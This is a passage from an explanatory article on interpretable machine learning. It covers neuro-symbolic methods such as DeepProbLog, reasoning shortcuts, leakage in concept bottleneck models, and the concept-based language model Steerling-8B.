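|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, no penalty | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Paths, with penalty | 83.1% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
| Rankings, no penalty | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Rankings, with penalty | 72.4% | 13.6% | 55.3% |

With the penalty, predictions satisfied the rule far more often, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still violated it. Because the rule is not applied after training, even a network with no violations in training could violate it on a new input. About 41% of the predicted paths satisfied the rule but were still wrong.

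Listing every permitted combination quickly becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no outputs already have more than a million combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same total without the list. For some rules, this conversion is very hard. Fuzzy logic is an alternative that needs less computation. It gives each statement a degree of truth and replaces words such as "and" with arithmetic. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of methods that combine networks with logic, warn that fuzzy versions of equivalent rules can differ. For example, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if "and" means multiplication and A has a truth value of 0.6, "A and A" has a value of 0.36. The semantic loss depends only on what a rule means, so rewording the rule doesn't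 change it.

### A layer that applies the rule

*DeepProbLog* (2018) takes the other approach. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced a programming language in which a neural network supplies probabilities to a logic program and the program computes the answer. Their best-known demonstration learns to recognise handwritten digits from sums. Each training example contains two images and the total of their digits, without a label for either digit. The program needs one rule:

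`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B`

In words, images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and A + B equals Z. The `digit` part is a neural network that outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The programmer supplies the addition, and the network learns to recognize the digits.

Suppose the images show 3 and 5, so the label is 8. Partway through training, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 for 3 and 0.3 for 2, and the second a probability of 0.6 for 5 and 0.4 for 6. The logic layer finds the pairs that add up to 8 and combines their probabilities:

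P(sum = 8) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62. Because this is ordinary arithmetic, training can work backwards through it to the network's weights. A small increase in the probability of 3 raises the total by 0.6 times that amount, while the same increase for 2 raises it by only 0.4 times that amount. The probabilities for an image must add up to 1, so training makes 3 more likely and 2 less likely.

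This example moves the network towards the correct digits only because it already favoured 3 and 5. If it had favoured 2 and 6 by the same margin, the same label would have pushed it further towards the wrong digits. Other examples that pair the same digits with different ones would have to correct that error.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) reports 97.2% accuracy on sums of two digits after training on 30,000 pairs, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network that chose among the 19 possible totals. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog reached 67.2% and the ordinary network 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's result varied widely between runs. The digit network could then be used to add two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy and no further training. Digit recognition was already an easy problem by then, and the new part was learning it inside a general logic program from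 sums alone.

A logic layer belongs in the lower right cell of the grid because the network computes its answer from the symbols. Unlike a penalty, the layer guarantees that the answer follows the rule. If the network assigns probability 1 to the digits 2 and 3, the answer is 5, on new images as well as old ones. But the guarantee covers only the step from digits to sum. The digits themselves can still be wrong, just as a correctly formatted output can be false, because nothing in the rule connects the symbol "3" to the shape of a 3.

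### Correct answers from reversed symbols

Exclusive-or shows how badly that connection can fail. The function takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a network learns from pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, with only the exclusive-or as a label. It could learn to take every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0:

| Images | Network's symbols | Exclusive-or of the symbols | Correct label |
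|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that flips both bits still gets every label right and always satisfies the rule, because flipping both never changes whether they match, but each of its symbols means the opposite of what was intended. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a solution like this one, which achieves the best possible training score with concepts that don't match the intended ones. (Leakage is a different fault, in which a concept's value carries extra information that its name does not describe.) Training longer cannot remove a shortcut, because the network makes no errors to learn from. Labels for the final answer may therefore test only whether the network obeys the rule, not whether its symbols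 have the right meaning.

The 2019 DeepProbLog paper had already reported the problem. In one experiment, each image showed two coins, and the label indicated only whether they had landed the same way up, which is exclusive-or in another form. The network learned the intended meanings in 11 of 100 runs and a logically equivalent alternative, such as heads and tails reversed, in 33. It did not solve the task in the other 56. In another experiment, a third image showing the sum of the first two replaced the numerical label. The network soon classified every image as zero, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule.

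A shortcut does no harm if people only need the final answer, but it can if they rely on the symbols as an explanation or in a new task. A driving network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will correctly stop for both, but it will report a red light when there is only a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network's concepts in an ambulance, with an added rule that it can ignore red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then fail to stop for pedestrians.

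### When shortcuts can occur

The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a way to count the shortcuts in a task:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

Here g is a combination of true symbol values, such as the two bits in a pair of images, and β is the rule that turns symbols into a label. Each α is a reading the network could learn, assigning a combination of symbols to every g. The bracket equals 1 if a reading gives the right label for every combination in the training data. The final −1 removes the correct reading from the count.

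For exclusive-or on two bits, a network that looks at both images together could read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs with the same label. That allows 2⁴ = 16 readings, 15 of which are shortcuts. If one network has to read each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is the swap in the table. Using addition as the rule would rule out the swap too, because two zeros would be read as two ones and add up to 2 instead of 0.

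The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the readings the network can learn, and the loss, since an extra loss term can rule out some readings. More data helps only if it adds new combinations. With three bits, a network that reads all the bits together has 65,535 shortcuts even when every combination is in the training data. In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on this task with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and a fuzzy method, and kept 30 near-perfect networks for each. All 90 had learned a shortcut, but none did when the networks had to process each bit separately. An odd number of bits helps because a network shared across the bits would get every label wrong if it swapped 0 and 1.

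If the count is zero, correct labels can be enough for a network to learn the right symbols. The overview describes a proof that a network with the best possible score must then have the right symbols. The proof assumes that each image determines its symbols, that the symbols determine the label, and that the logic layer gives no advantage to hedging between readings with different answers. Digit addition meets these conditions when the training data contain every pair and one network reads each digit separately.

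Engineers can therefore look for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a tool that estimates how many there are. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and offers a procedure that checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. In one of its examples, a network learns four digits from sums, and exchanging 1 and 2 satisfies every constraint. A task can still have a shortcut even if no exchange of two values satisfies the constraints. The counting tool also assumes that the network processes objects separately, because the calculation would otherwise be too large. If the tool finds no shortcuts, that result doesn't apply to a network that processes a whole street scene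 at once.

Sometimes an extra rule removes the ambiguity. For example, a rule that red and green lights can't appear together stops a network from reporting a red light when the image shows a pedestrian beside a green light. But adding a rule to addition would turn it into a different operation.

### Adding labels for the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the coin experiment, ten examples that also gave the side of one coin raised the share of runs that learned the intended meanings from 11% to 92%.

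Real scenes are harder. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on dashboard-camera images, using 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and rules linking these concepts to four driving actions. The scores below are F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false detections and have a maximum of 100. The "spreading term" is added to the loss to discourage the network from using only a few concept values.

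| Training | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With spreading term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Training with concept labels made the symbols much more accurate but lowered the score on actions by about three points. Choosing between the two networks by their driving decisions would therefore have favored the one with less accurate concepts. Some of the labels were also wrong. Many left-turn examples weren't labeled with the concepts that should have permitted the turn, so the network learned to miss those concepts.

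Concept labels can also fail on a simple task. The researchers trained networks to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each containing two even digits or two odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on sums and 0.1 on digits. Adding concept labels left the digit score at 0.1, but adding the spreading term as well raised it to 88.0. A further term, which required the network to reconstruct the images, raised it to 96.2. With the semantic loss, using the labels and both terms gave a digit score of only 47.2, even though the network scored 99.5 on sums.

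Newer work tries to prevent shortcuts with fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) averages the network's activations over a few labelled examples of each concept to form a prototype, then assigns each new input the concept with the closest prototype. This greatly reduces the number of possible shortcuts if examples of each concept form a distinct cluster. According to the overview, the method prevented all shortcuts in variants of digit addition and in two tasks with simple shapes, but not in the driving task.

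### Training on several tasks

Training on a second task can rule out interpretations of the inputs that the first task allows. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned only their sums, 37.6 when it learned only their products, and 99.8 when it learned both together. The semantic loss and the fuzzy method also scored above 98 when they learned both.

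The choice of training examples still matters, because a network can sometimes get both the sums and the products right while misreading the digits. The overview states that sums and products together leave only the correct reading for a training set with two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. But a network that swapped 4 and 5 would still get a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because neither operation depends on order. Adding the pair 4 with 3 would remove this shortcut, because a network that read the 4 as a 5 couldn't get both a sum of 7 and a product of 12.

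### Measuring uncertainty

If a shortcut remains, it would help for the network to have low confidence in the symbols it affects, but existing networks tend to be very confident in them. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks, pushes them toward different interpretations of the symbols, and averages their predictions. For example, one network might mistake pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging then lowers confidence in both concepts, while confidence in green lights stays high.

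*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single network often cannot express this kind of doubt if it treats symbols as independent, which makes the calculations faster. For images of 1 and 0 with an exclusive-or label of 1, a suitably uncertain network would give a probability of 0.5 to each of the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the two bits are independent and each has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, the network also gives a probability of 0.25 to each of (1, 1) and (0, 0), which have the wrong label. Its probability for the correct label falls to 0.5, so training pushes it to commit to one reading, whether or not that reading is right.

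The overview reports that 5 to 10 networks are enough for BEARS, and that a 2026 method based on a single, more flexible network matches or improves on it. People can use both methods to choose which concepts to label next, which takes fewer labels than choosing by an ordinary network's confidence, but neither method corrects the symbols. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

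### Changing the logic layer

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) changed how the logic connects to the network, partly by encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix. They found that such choices are critical to reducing shortcuts. A new logic layer can make training less likely to end in a shortcut, but it can't remove one in which the network is certain of every symbol, because all layers that apply the same rule give the same answer to the same definite symbols. The exclusive-or swap therefore works equally well with any of them.

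None of these remedies has solved the driving task. The August 2026 revision of the overview lists ten. Four of them, including concept labels, had not prevented all shortcuts in that task, and the other six had not been tested.

Researchers can also inspect the symbols after training and rename them. A few labelled images would show that the exclusive-or network had swapped 0 and 1, and exchanging the two names would correct the error. Renaming works only if the network uses a different symbol for each concept, so it cannot fix a network that uses one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights.

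## Do the named concepts inside a network keep their meaning?

If the training data had labelled every concept, the loss would have penalized a network for mistaking pedestrians for red lights. Researchers use such labels to train a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts from which the network must compute its output. Each training example gives both the right answer and the right value of each concept. But a concept can match its labels almost perfectly and still carry information that its name does not describe, a problem called leakage.

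### Two losses and three ways to train

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the network, g, turns an image x into a list of concept values ĉ. A second part, f, turns those values into an answer ŷ without seeing the image:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

One loss, L_Y, measures errors in the answer, and another, L_C, measures errors in the concepts. There are three ways to combine them:

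- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. After training, f has to work with g's predictions instead.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by reducing L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the importance of the concepts.

Only joint training lets errors in the answer change how the network computes its concepts.

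Koh and colleagues tested all three on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Radiologists had rated ten concepts for each X-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

| Training | Bird species correct | Bird attributes wrong | Typical error in knee grade |
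|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 9.3% (read by probes) | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points on the bird task. It did not hurt performance on the knee task, where the sequential network matched the ordinary one with about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. The bottleneck probably did better because many species share an attribute, so the network learns it against many backgrounds.

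The bird labels are the same for every bird of a species. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote, so if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all of them are. A network can therefore predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak.

### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that what the network marked as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct the bone spur value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on birds, although several groups of attributes had to be corrected to make a large difference. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

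Independent training benefited most from corrections, because its f had learned from true values. In the jointly trained bird network, f worked with raw scores that have no fixed value for "yes", so each correction had to use a high or low score from the training data. Using probabilities instead made corrections work better but raised the share of misidentified birds from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Koh and colleagues trained one knee network jointly with a λ of only 0.01, so training weighted the answer far more heavily than the concepts. The network's answers got slightly worse when it received the true concept values, which should not happen if the network's concept values represent the concepts they are named after.

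### Information in the decimals

Leakage can make true values harmful in this way. Suppose two bird species both have wing bars, and a jointly trained network reports "has wing bars" as 0.91 for the first species and 0.93 for the second. Both values count as a correct "yes". But f can learn to compute

P(second species) = σ(400(ĉ − 0.92))

which is 0.02 for the first bird and 0.98 for the second. The decimals now carry the species, while the name of the concept stays the same.

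The concept loss barely penalizes this. With the logarithmic loss from the loan example, it averages 0.0834 whether the two values are 0.91 and 0.93 or both are 0.92. Separating the values reduces the loss on the answer from 0.69 to 0.02, so joint training strongly favors separating them.

Suppose an expert confirms that the first bird has wing bars and sets the value to 1. The formula then gives the second species a probability of almost 1, so the expert's accurate input makes a correct prediction wrong.

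### The experiments that exposed leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks on knee X-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. The best jointly trained network did about as well as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which had no concepts. Networks with sequential or independent training had errors much closer to those of the predictor given true values.

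Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph affected each bird concept. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. That may be because all birds of a species had the same labels, and the researchers suspected their mapping methods were poorly suited to the task.

Their results suggested that separate training might solve the problem, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it was not enough. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. Then they trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two probabilities. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Although g was never trained to tell odd from even, its probability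 for "is a 4" still varied with the main way the images differed from one another, and f could use that variation.

Leakage was worse when a concept was missing. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated concepts were true, but the bottleneck included only two of the three. A network given the true values of those two had a ranking score of 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to represent the missing concept, but it did not reliably do so, and the named concepts continued to leak. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other.

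### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage directly. Their formulas use H(y), the uncertainty about y, and I(a; b), the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The concepts-task leakage score asks how much more the network's value for concept i reveals about the answer than the true label does:

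CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

If the data contain only the two species with wing bars, in equal numbers, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label is always "yes", so it gives no information about the species, but the values 0.91 and 0.93 identify it exactly. The score is therefore 1, the maximum.

The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

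Real concepts often occur together, as black wings and black tails do, so the second term subtracts the connection that is already in the labels. Averaging over concepts or pairs gives one score of each kind for the whole network.

Parisini and colleagues compared their two leakage scores with what happens when someone corrects every concept. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the network's own f when it receives those concepts. In one comparison, two networks that classified images of simple 3D shapes were both essentially perfect on concepts and answers. When the true concepts were inserted, one network was still perfect, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second network's concepts had already been right after rounding, so the corrections did little more than round them. Both leakage scores were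 higher for this network.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. It was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions, where leakage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score. For interconcept leakage, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, and three were not significant. An older measure did worse than concepts-task leakage on every dataset but better than interconcept leakage on three.

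Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes:

- The concept loss has too little weight. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and very high values sometimes stopped the network from learning the task.
- The concept values can hold more than the labels do. Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, even though the labels were only yes or no.
- The concept set is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
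- The final predictor is too simple for the task, so g has to do some of its work. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

They advise developers to first train several predictors on the true concepts. If even a complex predictor does badly, the concepts are probably incomplete, and if no more labels are available, the task does not suit this approach. Otherwise, developers should choose concept values no more detailed than the labels and use the two scores to set λ. The fourth cause makes this advice hard to follow because a simple weighted sum is the easiest predictor to read but may cause the concepts to encode extra information.

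### What the repairs cost

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes small differences, such as that between 0.91 and 0.93. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from unrelated concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test with shuffled concept labels. The accuracy of a yes-or-no bottleneck fell to around chance, while a "label-free" one, which does not use human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as before.

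Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". It may not remove all leakage either. Identifying one of 200 species takes only about eight bits, so 112 yes-or-no attributes have ample room to encode the species. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that irrelevant yes-or-no concepts can still pass information to the predictor. Parisini and colleagues treat yes-or-no bottlenecks as free of leakage by definition, but they also require independent training, in which f sees only true labels and so cannot learn a code hidden in g's mistakes.

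*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that independent training prevents the network's two parts from adapting to each other. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the independently trained network misidentified 24.0% of the birds and the jointly trained one 19.9%, though some of the joint network's advantage may have come from leakage.

With a larger concept set, a network needs less leakage to predict accurately. Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor given the true values of all 112 bird attributes was almost always right, while one given only 22 was right 83.6% of the time. But someone has to label the extra concepts, and each extra probability can carry leaked information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grew with the number of concepts when the concepts were random.

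*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps detailed values but adds a loss term that trains each value to be predictable from the concept's true label alone, which removes information unrelated to the concept. In the wing-bar example, this would push 0.91 and 0.93 together. The loss term cannot supply a missing concept, so a network that relied on leakage to make up for one should lose accuracy.

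### A case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a network without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of species, compared with 73.3% for a version with a residual of 500 unnamed units.

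Large residuals usually make corrections useless, because f can ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this with an extra loss term,

L_int = L_Y(f(ĉ with the true concepts inserted), y)

which penalises wrong answers after a full correction. Correcting concepts then improved accuracy, as it should. For each species, the five units with the largest weights in f overlapped with those of the independent network by 4.3 out of five on average. Two independent networks with different random starts overlapped by 4.45, and without the extra term the overlap was only 2.0.

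This is good evidence that the network uses the named concepts in roughly the intended way. The explanation is still incomplete, because the 22 values don't show what the 500 other units contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free network with the same concepts would explain no more and be much less accurate. That is a fair answer for someone who wants accurate predictions they can correct, but less so for someone who needs to know everything that affected a decision. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. If "tumour grade" also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

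A good response to corrections also doesn't prove that leakage is low. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers, often respond well because their training includes corrected concepts. Parisini and colleagues found heavy leakage in these models, and cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

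### Adding concepts to a finished network

The post hoc concept bottleneck leaves the original layers frozen, and its main advantage is that it needs far fewer labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with an ordinary bottleneck on bird images, using the same frozen layers for both. Their figures are lower than those of Koh and colleagues, who retrained a different network.

| Network | Bird species correct |
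|---|---|
| Original | 61.2% |
| Post hoc bottleneck | 58.8% |
| Post hoc bottleneck with residual | 61.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, every training image labelled | 62.9% |

The ordinary bottleneck was slightly better with full labels, but it needed about 20 times as many labels to match the post hoc version. For everyday photographs, the post hoc method can take its concept directions from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space, instead of from labelled images. On the task with 100 classes, using CLIP raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%. CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for.

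People can also edit the predictor for all images at once. In ten tests, the training images for one class all contained a misleading object, such as a dog in every picture of a table. Removing the weight that connected the object to the class, and rescaling the other weights, raised average accuracy on images without the object from 65.6% to 75.0%. With a residual, accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the residual still contained information about the object.

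These accuracy figures do not show that the concepts match their names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with the same number of random ones and got nearly the same accuracy. A predictor can reconstruct an activation from enough random measurements of it, so the bottleneck no longer limits the information the predictor can use.

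They then used artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. They compared the usual learned predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Answers correct, learned predictor | Answers correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
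| True labels, different-looking pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible with the learned predictor. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though 85% of the concept values were right. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Since most concepts are absent from any given image, a bottleneck that marks most of them absent can still have high concept accuracy.

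Random errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but consistent errors, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, made the bottleneck learn the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting consistent errors by correlating them with the network's activations. By that measure, Grounding DINO was the best of three labelling models, yet it had the worst result with the fixed rule. Their check for a mismatch between the concept pictures and the task pictures worked better. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The easier they were to tell apart, the more often the concepts were wrong on the task, with a correlation above 0.9. A developer can run this check without concept labels for the task.

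## Can a large language model be trained around named concepts?

A bird classifier can work from 112 labelled attributes, but a large language model writes about subjects as different as medicine and tax law, so it would need many thousands of concepts. Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, had other language models do the labelling. Its 8-billion-weight model, Steerling-8B, computes the score of every token it writes as a sum of concept contributions plus a residual. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built and tested the model.

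### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). An open-weight model from Mistral gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags. For a passage about fishing in a *Pokémon* episode, the tags included "anime", "storytelling" and "lighthearted". The model produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms.

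The researchers grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that the Mistral model rated as incoherent. They used the same model to name the rest, then merged near-duplicates. Adding short lists for tone, demographic references and safety topics brought the library to 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

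A language model rated the labels' relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the library concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, 2.94.

Because a language model chose the names, a fluent name could hide a cluster that means nothing to people. To check, Madsen and colleagues collected words that are unusually common in text with a given concept, using

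lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.2% of the text labelled with a concept but 0.01% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only the high-lift words for 100 concepts and rated whether each set of words formed a recognisable idea. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their ratings, and called 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well several names fitted the words, without knowing the source of each name. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

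The comparison somewhat favoured the library, because the language model had named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags, while the people had only the word list. The study tested the library rather than Steerling-8B, so it shows that "tourism" is a sensible name for a group of texts, but not that a number inside the network corresponds to tourism.

### The concept layer

In an ordinary language model, the last activation h goes straight to an output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

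h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum over the named concepts, each of which has a learned direction K and a strength k between 0 and 1. The second, û, is a similar sum over about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever remains.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y), with φ_c(y) = k_c K_c · W_y

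where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token, φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual's contribution.

Suppose a model replying to a loan application gives the word "refuse" a score of 5.0, with 2.5 coming from a concept named "credit risk", 1.5 from a second concept and 1.0 from the residual. The two concepts account for 80% of the score. Removing "credit risk" while keeping the other contributions fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.5. The model might still write "refuse", because the removal also changes the scores of other words, and "approve" might lose just as much.

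The three parts add up exactly to h, whatever the concepts are, because the residual contains everything the concepts leave out. When the finished model runs normally, its output layer therefore receives the same activation it would have received without the concept layer. Unlike a strict concept bottleneck, this layer doesn't limit what can reach the answer, so the concepts matter only as far as training makes the model rely on them.

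Training does this with three additions to the language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

L_concept penalises wrong concept predictions. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once,

1 − Π_t (1 − k_c,t)

where k_c,t is the strength of concept c at token t. Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens give 0.93. L_rec trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones miss, and L_indep discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also deletes parts of the residual at random, which makes it a less dependable route to the answer.

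To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, much as independent training does in an ordinary concept bottleneck. They phased this out towards the end because a model in use has no labels, but doing so allows leakage to return.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions.

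| Condition | What it requires | Status in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | Holds by construction |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Holds by construction for changes made in the concept layer |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the change | Holds by construction for hiding an input token; for concepts, depends on the change |
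| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the concept's value encodes | Needs measurement |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the output | Needs measurement |

Agreement means that

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ_y is the observed change in the score, Δ̂ℓ_y is the predicted one and ξ is the tolerance. In the loan example both changes are −2.5, so the condition holds even with a tolerance of zero.

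Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64. Its developers chose this unusual architecture so that researchers could validly test whether a word in the prompt mattered by hiding it. The model has trained on many inputs with hidden words, whereas an ordinary language model has not. However, the method that scores each input word also uses blends of the real token and the placeholder for a hidden one, which the model never saw in training.

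The first three conditions can hold even if a concept leaks. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Removing that concept still changes the score by the predicted amount. None of the four measures they track across model sizes tests directly for leakage.

### How much the names explain

Coverage in Steerling-8B comes from the formula

coverage = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

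and averaged 87.6% after the model's second stage of training. That figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the 1.5 in the loan example came from an unnamed concept, coverage would still be 80%, although concepts with names would supply only half of the score. The formula also ignores signs. Contributions of +6 from named concepts, −5 from unnamed ones and +4 from the residual make a score of 5 with 73% coverage, yet the concepts together supply only one of the five points.

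Researchers can try to name the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding a concept for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode. These names are post hoc explanations and need the same checks as the labels on sparse autoencoder features.

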